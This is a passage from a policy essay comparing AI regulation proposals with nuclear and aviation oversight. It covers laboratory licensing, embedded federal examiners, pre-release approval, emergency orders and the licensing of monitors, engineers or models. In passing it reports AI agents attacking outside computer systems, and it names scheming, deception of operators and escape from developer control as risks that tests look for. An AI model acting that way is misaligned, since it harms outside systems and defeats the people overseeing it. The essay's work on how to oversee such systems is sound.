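| Design control (nuclear) | Independent checks of training methods, safeguards and later changes against written requirements | None; the written requirements are missing |
| Control of suppliers (nuclear) | Checks on purchased data, training environments and computing services | None that covers the whole supply chain |
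| Handling and storage (nuclear) | Security of the weights | Company policies and RAND's proposed controls |
| Hold points, where work stops until someone consents (nuclear) | Release authority: a named person who must agree before a run continues or a model goes into use | Voluntary guidelines on approvals |
| Test limits and calibrated instruments (nuclear) | Pass marks fixed in advance, and evidence that a test measures the intended capability | None |
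| Corrective action (nuclear) | An incident register that records causes, repairs and follow-up | Reports of serious incidents under state law |
| Audits (nuclear) | Regular checks by people with no responsibility for the work | Voluntary audits; bills in Congress would require them |

Requirements about people and responsibilities carry over fairly easily, since a laboratory can give someone the power to stop a run without solving any scientific problem. The gaps are mostly in requirements that an inspector would need a technical standard to check. Operations specifications are an exception that a regulator could start writing now, because they mainly require the laboratory to describe what it intends to do.

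An airline usually buys its aircraft from a manufacturer that the FAA has certificated separately, while a laboratory designs, builds and runs its own models. A laboratory's license would therefore have to cover building models as well as running them, which makes the nuclear program the better precedent for training and the airline's certificate the better precedent for operation.

### Inspectors who work on site

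The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating power reactors rather than relying on a company's own audits. These inspectors are federal employees and can watch the work from day to day. An NRC presentation on quality assurance quotes the federal law that makes it a crime to forcibly impede them while they work.

AI laboratories have begun to accept something similar. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside laboratories and committed Anthropic to hosting them. In November he outlined legislation that would require laboratories to do so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" and that the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe.

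Until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators need a company's invitation, and the company can narrow their access or ask them to leave. A reactor operator cannot do that to the NRC. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September has the same weakness. It provides for internal and external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it is voluntary.

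*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document published in November, proposes placing a team of federal examiners inside each company developing the most advanced models. The proposal is based on the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while the company was building a model rather than after an incident. Their work would be limited to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions.

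The framework is less clear about what happens when an examiner finds a serious problem. In a passage mainly about defense contractors, it proposes civil liability for companies that conceal risks or ignore warnings, but it does not mention a license or specify whether an examiner could halt a training run. Liability can take years to settle, as Marcus pointed out in 2023. If laboratories were licensed, an examiner could get the regulator to suspend permission for one activity, such as unattended internal use, while the rest of the laboratory kept working. That power seems more useful than liability after a year in which laboratories' own agents attacked outside computer systems.

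It also matters who employs the examiners. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) would begin with government examiners who check that each developer meets binding federal standards. Accredited private verifiers would assist them only once the market for verification was robust enough to resist capture. That order is sensible because a private verifier has a reason to please the client that pays it. Government examiners can also grow too close to a company after years in its offices, but they do not depend on it for their salaries.

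### Whether good paperwork can hide an unsafe model

Hartzog's 2023 complaint about half-measures also applies to an organization license, since a laboratory with complete records could still build a dangerous model. METR (2025) published a template safety framework drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly from SB 53 and existing company policies, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

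Appendix B has the same limitation. Its design controls help a company turn the design bases into correct drawings and procedures, but a company that follows them will still build a bad plant if the design bases are wrong. The NRC therefore reviews the reactor's design as well as the program.

Nuclear construction also shows that a program can exist on paper but fail in practice. In the 1970s and early 1980s, several US plants developed serious quality problems during construction even though Appendix B applied to them. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio abandoned its almost finished reactor in 1984 and converted the site to coal. That year the NRC published NUREG-1055, a study for Congress that blamed such failures mainly on utility managers who had not kept control of their projects. The NRC still includes the study in *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055*,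 its collection of quality assurance references for new reactors.

Zimmer's failure was in its management, which an organization license is supposed to examine and a review of the reactor's design would have missed. A critic of licensing could still cite Zimmer as proof that approved paperwork guarantees very little. A regulator should therefore watch how a company works and not just read its manuals, which is a strong argument for inspectors on site.

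Supporters also reply by pointing to Appendix B's rules for work that is hard to inspect afterwards. Where inspecting the finished product is impossible or disadvantageous, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. Welding and heat treatment also require qualified workers using qualified procedures. Model weights are an extreme case of a hard-to-inspect product, because nobody can read through them and find a hidden tendency to deceive, and tests sample only some of what a model might do. Controlling how a model is made may therefore be the best option available.

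This reply is good but incomplete, because engineers can qualify a welding procedure by making sample welds and breaking them, and there is no comparably reliable way to show that a training method produces trustworthy models. Someone also has to decide what counts as good enough. In September 2026, ARI and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set mandatory safety standards, with independent evaluations of the models. That would make it much harder for a laboratory to pass on paperwork alone, but the regulator would then be judging models as well as companies.

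## The case for approving each model before release

Even a licensed laboratory could train a dangerous model, so supporters of pre-release approval would have a regulator or its delegate decide whether each new model could be released. A laboratory would have to show that the model was safe enough before selling access to it, much as Boeing has to show that a new design meets airworthiness standards before an airline can carry passengers in it.

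### Amodei's proposal for an FAA-style regulator

In June 2026, three months before he called for evaluators inside laboratories, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for AI regulation modeled on agencies like the FAA. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if their makers or users are careless. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk:

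- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the system
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. In either case, the government would decide what to do about the results. It could block or reverse a release only if the model presented unacceptable risks in one of the four areas. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favoritism.

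Amodei previously supported weaker rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, have since shown that the risks are real. He welcomed the Trump administration's executive order on AI as an incremental step, but wanted binding rules. He also thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then need stricter regulation than he proposes now.

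The comparison with the FAA suggests a stricter requirement than any on Amodei's list. To get a type certificate, a manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its design complies. Amodei would make testing mandatory, but the government would have to find that a model was too risky in order to block its release. If it made no finding, the laboratory could presumably release the model without the government's approval.

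### Why demand proof before a sale

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for certifying frontier models, begins with a mass drug poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company had sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

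Massengill could have run a toxicity test more easily than anyone else, but it had no legal reason to. Similarly, an AI laboratory knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the published report. The laboratory benefits from any gap in the evidence if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, but the same gap delays its product if the laboratory has to prove that the model is safe.

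Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the company does next, based at least partly on the test results. The regulator needs the veto because a company could otherwise ignore an alarming result, and it needs the required tests because it would otherwise have little evidence on which to base a decision. The power to refuse approval also gives the regulator more influence over how companies test, because they know it will reject evidence it cannot use.

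Requiring approval changes a company's incentives long before the final decision. The regulator usually has a higher bar for release than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they expect to face the same regulator again and have a reason to keep its trust. The same should be true of AI laboratories, which often replace their leading models. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

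There are two further reasons to require approval before release. First, *Certified Safe* lists "safety skimping" among the dangers of the current race, and a laboratory could not get ahead by skipping tests if all its rivals had to pass them too. Second, some releases are irreversible. A regulator can order a laboratory to switch off an API, but it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied.

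Carpenter and Ezell themselves are cautious about applying approval regulation to AI. Approval works for drugs partly because regulators can tell what the product is, who is developing it and whether the tests took place. They also know most of the ways a drug can go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it, but nobody has comparable figures for a model escaping its developer's control. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

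This is a serious objection to any approval process meant to certify that a model is safe in general. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's version, which covers only four named risks, though his regulator would have to approve a model that was dangerous only in some other way. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with weaker rules could make approval regulation for AI workable.

### The five stages in *Certified Safe*

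*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's type certification process for a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would cover models that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, with some flexibility for unusual designs just below that number. The company would need the agency's consent to move from one stage to the next.

1. **Ideation.** The company discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much computing power it expects to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
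2. **Before training.** The company submits details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will develop, and its safety and security measures. It may not start training until the agency grants a Training Authorization. For major projects, a board of officials and independent experts oversees the certification.
3. **Training.** While the agency monitors the training run, the two sides draw up a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements for release. The company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
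4. **Showing compliance.** The company runs the experiments, and the agency verifies them and compares the results with the list. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card with the conditions for legal use.
5. **After release.** The company keeps up the required safety and security measures. The agency watches for new behavior and can order a recall.

The third stage borrows most from aviation. The company and the agency agree on what counts as success before they see the results, so the company can't pick a convenient standard afterwards. The plan depends on someone being able to write the list of requirements, and *Certified Safe* counts this among its main unsolved problems, along with designing reliable experiments for each requirement. A company might also falsify its results or secretly use an uncertified model for its own work.

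The second stage goes further than most proposals because a finished model can be stolen even if the laboratory never releases it. *Certified Safe* suggests that an early version of the scheme could omit this stage and add it once models become more attractive to thieves. It predicts few applications, since few companies can afford to train at this scale, but warns that better algorithms could make the threshold a poor way to select which models need approval.

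### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Nextgov reported that the bill would ban deploying advanced models until they met set safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria.

The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever was needed for the program, which could include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training.

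The program would offer standardized, classified testing, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or hostile states. Testers would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who design or operate it), and significant harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

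Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with the duties to participate and provide materials. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. "Deploy" means giving people outside the developer's custody access to the system, including by publishing it as open source, so a laboratory's internal use would not trigger the ban.

In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, S. 2938 would require testing without giving the Secretary a veto. A developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible report could still release its model. The Secretary might be able to delay a release by asking for more material, but could not refuse it because of the results.

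The senators may have intended this as a first step. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, with recommendations on certification and licensing, and update it every year. The program would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is a sensible way to learn what a real approval requirement should test, but it would not create one.

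Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents attacked outside computer systems that summer. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November elections.

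### From prior approval to a court order

Other proposals would let the government stop a model, but they differ in who must act first and what that party must show. Prior approval, as in *Certified Safe*, is the strongest because the laboratory has to wait for a decision. Under the rest, a laboratory that has met its testing and reporting duties can release its model unless someone intervenes.

Anthropic's policy framework (2026), published with Amodei's essay, sets out several versions of a veto. An agency could act if a laboratory had not completed the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the laboratory fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one optional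 safeguard, the agency could not rely on its own assessment of the risk, so it would have to let a model through if the laboratory and its evaluator both judged it safe.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill that would license independent verifiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a laboratory could not avoid the order by making a slightly different copy.

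The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The laboratory would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The laboratory could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and a laboratory that violated it could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

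"Catastrophic" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon but allows the disaster to come later, which would make the power broader than it first sounds. It is still an emergency power. A model would fail the verifiers' test if its expected benefits did not outweigh its catastrophic risk, but that alone might not meet the condition for an order.

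A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Developers would also have to maintain the ability to slow down or shut down their models.

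The weakest of these powers is in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

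| Proposal | If the government does nothing | Who can stop the model | What justifies stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval (*Certified Safe*) | The laboratory may not train or release it | The regulator, by withholding approval | The laboratory has not shown that the model meets every requirement |
| Veto (Anthropic, June framework) | The laboratory may release it after testing and reporting | An agency, directly or through a court | Inadequate reports or evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
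| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | The laboratory may release it | The Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Court order (Anthropic's autumn draft) | The laboratory may release it | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | A near-term risk above the damage or casualty figures, from one of three causes |

Anthropic's draft uses much the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, and both borrow from California law. The main difference is who has to go to court. Under the House bill, the Secretary can stop the model and the laboratory has to challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government persuades a judge to stop it.

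The draft falls far short of FAA-style approval before release. The FAA can refuse a type certificate because a manufacturer has not shown that the seats would hold in a crash. It does not need to predict a particular crash, estimate the deaths or go to court first. If the FAA had only the powers in Anthropic's draft, Boeing could sell an untested airliner until the government convinced a judge that the plane would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives a similar example for AI, in which a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not meet the draft's threshold.

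The draft is also narrower than Amodei's June proposal. His four grounds for blocking a model included automated research and development, which is not among the draft's three. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill was consistent with the June framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This is true in a limited sense, because the framework listed court enforcement as one option and said policymakers could start with a lighter approach. But a reader of the June essay would have expected something closer to the FAA.

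Involving a judge is reasonable, because a government that can hold back any model could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or demand favors in return for approval. Anthropic had also recently faced a sudden federal restriction, when export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models for almost three weeks in June. But a court could also guard against abuse under a stronger approval requirement, by reviewing refusals quickly. That protection doesn't require such high casualty figures, or a rule that a model stays on the market while the government makes its case.

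### Who does the checking

Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification work. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's own employees can examine designs on the agency's behalf and find that they comply with the rules. The FAA still issues the type certificate. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

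Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the airplane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not.

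A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee reached similar conclusions and accused Boeing of withholding crucial information. The committee cited a 2016 survey at Boeing in which 39 percent of these employees reported potential undue pressure. Congress responded with a law requiring the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses for this role and barring the company from interfering with their work.

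These findings weaken the claim in *Certified Safe* that type certification is remarkably successful. *Certified Safe* cites as evidence that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the airplanes, even though the FAA had certified the design. Certification may still deserve much of the credit for aviation's safety record, but the quality of the checks matters as much as requiring approval.

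Private AI evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, since they would work for a separate organization, but they would still have a client to please. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator could still worry about losing next year's contract over a harsh one. Anthropic's June framework has better answers to this problem, which it calls "evaluator shopping". The government could rate evaluators on their rigor and randomly assign the best ones to laboratories, and an industry fund could pay them.

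The FRONTIER Act relies partly on the threat of losing a license. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the laboratory had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's willful misconduct. That protection might persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

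Boeing made MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, more powerful after engineers had assessed an earlier version. Having independent evaluators would not have solved that problem. An AI laboratory can change a model's training, tools or safeguards much faster than Boeing can change an airplane. An evaluator's approval should therefore apply only to the version the evaluator tested, and the laboratory should have to report later changes to the evaluator and the regulator.

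The regulator also needs enough experts to notice when a private evaluator has missed something. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would keep the government's power to step in whenever private evaluators failed, but that power would be of little use without the staff to exercise it. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the House bill, whose new office at the Department of Commerce would have to license the verifiers, oversee them and decide when to revoke a license.

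## The case for licensing people, and who they would be

Licensing a laboratory or approving its models gives the regulator power over a company, but little over the person inside it who ignores an alarm or hides a bad test result. Some people would therefore license individuals, who could then lose the right to do their jobs. Nuclear power and aviation both license people in fairly specific jobs, but it is harder to say who has such a job at an AI company.

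### How a reactor operator earns and keeps a license

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* requires trainee reactor operators to make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity before applying for a license. They can do this at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces its control room, but the simulator's physics must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. Applicants then take a written exam and an operating test.

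The written exam draws on 14 topics, from the theory of fission to the plant's radiation alarms and emergency procedures. Senior operators are tested on seven more, including how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. Examiners base the questions partly on a systematic analysis of the operators' work at that plant, so the exam tests knowledge of the specific job as well as general physics.

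In the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant and then works the controls, usually on a simulator. The applicant must recognize alarms and respond correctly, handle routine changes and emergencies, and work as part of the control-room team. A power company can write and grade the written exam if the NRC approves the questions, but the NRC (1998) kept the simulator and walk-through tests for its own examiners. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months. After a second failure the wait is six months, and after each later one it is two years.

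The license lasts six years and ends early if the operator leaves the company. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls alone again. Operators also take an operating test every year, have a medical examination every two years, and repeat a comprehensive written exam as part of their retraining.

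A licensed operator must be at the controls the whole time a reactor is running, as the NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) explains. Without this rule, the other requirements would achieve little, because the operator could be elsewhere when something went wrong. The NRC planned to propose changes to its operator rules in spring 2026, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), but the licensing requirements above were still in force in July.

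### What an airline pilot needs

Both pilots of an airliner need an airline transport pilot certificate and a type rating, which qualifies them to fly a particular type of aircraft. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) ordinarily requires pilots to be at least 23 and have 1,500 hours of flying time to get the certificate, though some with fewer hours can get a restricted version. *Pilot Qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a captain to have a further 1,000 hours of suitable experience, for example as an airline first officer. The practical test in the Code's *Flight proficiency* includes emergencies.

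The hours requirement is easy to check but may not measure a pilot's skill. Congress ordered it after a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had reacted wrongly to a stall warning, but he and the first officer had each already flown more than 1,500 hours. An AI license that depended on years of experience could have the same weakness.

Pilots must also show that their skills are current. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the aircraft type within the past 12 months, and another check or an approved simulator course within the past six. Its *Pilot qualification* section also requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in that type within the past 90 days, though those made in some simulators count.

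In return, the captain has a great deal of authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain directly responsible for operating the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. Reactor operators have a narrower power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a Part 53 plant may depart from its license conditions in an emergency only if a licensed operator of suitable rank approves first.

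### Why these jobs have licenses

Pilots and reactor operators control a machine in real time, so a mistake can do damage before a manager hears about it. They also have the authority to refuse to take off or to shut down the reactor. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for the machine without that authority. Examiners can also test their skill. For example, they know how a competent pilot should respond to an engine fire and can stage one in a simulator.

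Airline dispatchers fit this description less well because they never touch the controls, but they still need a personal certificate. On a domestic flight, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan a flight that cannot operate safely. A personal license can therefore make sense for someone at a desk who must make a safety decision about a particular flight.

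### Who would be the operator of an AI system

There are at least seven candidates for a personal license in AI, and none fits as well as a pilot.

| Candidate | In control in real time? | Able to stop the system? | Skill an examiner can test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | In a chat, less so with an agent | Only their own session | For particular uses |
| Engineer who deploys agents | Mainly during setup | Usually | Yes, in part |
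| Researcher who starts a training run | Partly, over weeks or months | Often, if the laboratory allows it | Running the job, but not predicting the result |
| Executive who approves release | No | Yes | No obvious exam |
| On-call monitor | Yes, through alarms and logs | If the laboratory allows it | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | No | Only if the law requires a favorable report | Yes, in part |
| The model | Yes | Only its own actions | Performance on tasks, but not hidden aims |

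Users have the most direct control, but usually the least need for a license. Hundreds of millions of people use chat assistants, mostly for things nobody needs permission to do. If the use is dangerous, the user often has a license already. A medical board can still discipline a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice. An exam also wouldn't stop someone who wanted to build a weapon and was skilled enough to pass it. For a model that can break into computer networks, checking who the users are would help more than testing their skill.

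An engineer who deploys agents is more like a dispatcher. The engineer decides which files and networks an agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval, then may leave it to work for hours. An examiner could give the engineer a badly configured agent and ask which permissions it doesn't need. Deciding who counts as an engineer would be difficult, because office workers can now set up simple agents themselves. A license would probably be practical only for deploying agents in sensitive places, such as a power company's control systems.

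A reactor operator knows how the reactor should respond to each control and can rehearse on an accurate simulator. A researcher has somewhat similar control over a training run, and can watch it, pause it or go back to an earlier version of the model, but nobody has a simulator that shows how the next frontier model will behave. An exam could show that the researcher knows how to run the job and whom to call when it goes wrong, but not that they can foresee what the model will learn.

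The best candidate for a license is the on-call monitor, who watches alarms and logs from running systems and can shut them down. A laboratory could train monitors on a copy of its own monitoring software, using recordings of past incidents and some planted failures. The regulator could base the exam on an analysis of the job, as the NRC does. This would require agreement on what a monitor should do when, say, an agent starts scanning networks unrelated to its task, but it would not require a settled science of AI safety. The license could cover one laboratory's systems, lapse if the monitor stops working regular shifts, and require a new test after a major change to the models or tools. It would do little good unless the monitor could stop a system without first asking the manager whose product depends on it.

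A human monitor may still be too slow. Thousands of agents can act at once, and the monitor mostly sees what automatic filters flag. Nuclear regulators faced a related problem with the automatic operator licenses in Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant qualifies for these licenses only if the company shows that the plant would meet its safety criteria without any human action and that no credible human error could disable its safety features.

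Even at these plants, the NRC can suspend an individual's license for conduct that endangers the plant, under *Generally licensed reactor operators* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Another section, *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, requires the company to ensure that its operators are qualified.

If regulators treated AI the same way, a laboratory could not avoid licensing its monitors just because agents are faster than people. It would have to show that its automatic safeguards work without human help and that a careless employee cannot switch them off, which would be hard after the agent attacks of the summer of 2026.

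### Licensing the model as a practitioner

The model controls what an AI system does more directly than any person, and in medicine there are proposals to license the model itself. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved or cleared it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues consider licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurses. Utah went beyond proposals in January 2026, when it began a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions by itself, with doctors reviewing an initial batch.

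Some features of medical licensing would suit AI. A license can confine a system to certain tasks, and a period of supervised practice might reveal mistakes that an exam missed. But passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, points out that AI systems excelled at tests for medical students but failed to produce accurate, useful notes from patients' records. Newer systems may do better at both, but a model's success at one task is still a poor guide to its success at another.

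A license also works partly because its holder fears losing it. Doctors know they could lose their livelihood, which presumably makes them more careful. There is no good reason to expect the same of a model. Withdrawing a model's license would usefully stop every copy at once, but a regulator could do the same by withdrawing approval of the product.

The NRC already treats automation as part of the machine. When a Part 53 reactor adjusts its output to match demand for electricity, the Code of Federal Regulations requires that either a licensed operator or an automated control system be able to refuse unsafe demands. The automated system does not get an operator's license. Leaving the system unlicensed seems better for AI too. If a hospital's model were a licensed practitioner, the hospital might argue that the model, rather than the hospital, was responsible for its mistakes, and an injured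 patient could get little compensation from the model.

### Sharma's case for licensing engineers

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation mainly license the people who operate and maintain machines. Most engineers who design airliners in the United States hold no personal license, because state licensing laws generally exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. The FAA examines the design and the company instead. Licensing AI researchers would therefore be more like licensing civil engineers than pilots. Civil engineers sign the plans for a bridge and are personally responsible for them.

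In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes licensing everyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would have to complete standardized training, demonstrate their competence before entering the field, and follow technical and ethical guidelines that the profession writes and updates. Colleagues or members of the public could accuse an engineer of malpractice before a professional tribunal, which could end the engineer's career.

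One of Sharma's main examples is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Within months, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, and they built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using them. Under her scheme, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice.

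Sharma thinks the alternatives are inadequate by themselves. Officials lack the expertise to regulate engineering decisions in detail and are vulnerable to capture by the industry. Plaintiffs struggle to win cases against technology companies. Rules that are expensive to follow can protect the companies that already dominate, and a review of the finished product comes after engineers have made the decisions that matter. She adds that even harsh critics of professional licensing accept it for work that takes great expertise, that customers cannot easily judge, and that affects the rest of society.

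Sharma's most persuasive argument is that licensing would give engineers more power inside their companies. If an engineer refuses to cut a corner today, the company can give the work to someone more willing. If every engineer needed a license, the replacement would also risk losing theirs. She hopes this would give engineers the confidence to slow the race between companies, and that professional ties would help them share information about risks that their employers now keep secret.

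Official status does not remove commercial pressure, as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA found. An independent license would give an engineer better protection, but the employer would still control pay and promotion.

David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, raised the idea at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

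### Whether there is enough to examine

Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice cases. He is more doubtful about doing so for AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature. American states began licensing doctors long before medicine had many effective treatments, which gives her argument some support.

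The history of software is less encouraging. Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed it as premature. The national council of state engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Few employers required the license, so few people had a reason to get one. A mandatory AI license would avoid that problem, but examiners would still have to work out what to ask.

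A licensing exam could already test whether engineers know not to test a model on its own training data, how to keep a record of changes, and when a result is too weak to support a product claim. Many of the COVID-19 errors were mistakes of this kind. But there is no established way to find out whether a frontier model is hiding its aims, so nobody can examine an engineer on it. Sharma's proposal is therefore stronger for ordinary commercial AI than for the models that most worry supporters of licensing.

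Team size is another problem. Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and a dangerous tendency could come from a combination of choices that each looked reasonable, so a tribunal would struggle to decide whose license to take away. Civil engineering deals with this by making one licensed engineer answer for the team's plans, but that engineer can check the calculations for a bridge. Someone who signed off a frontier model would be vouching for behavior that no one knows how to verify.

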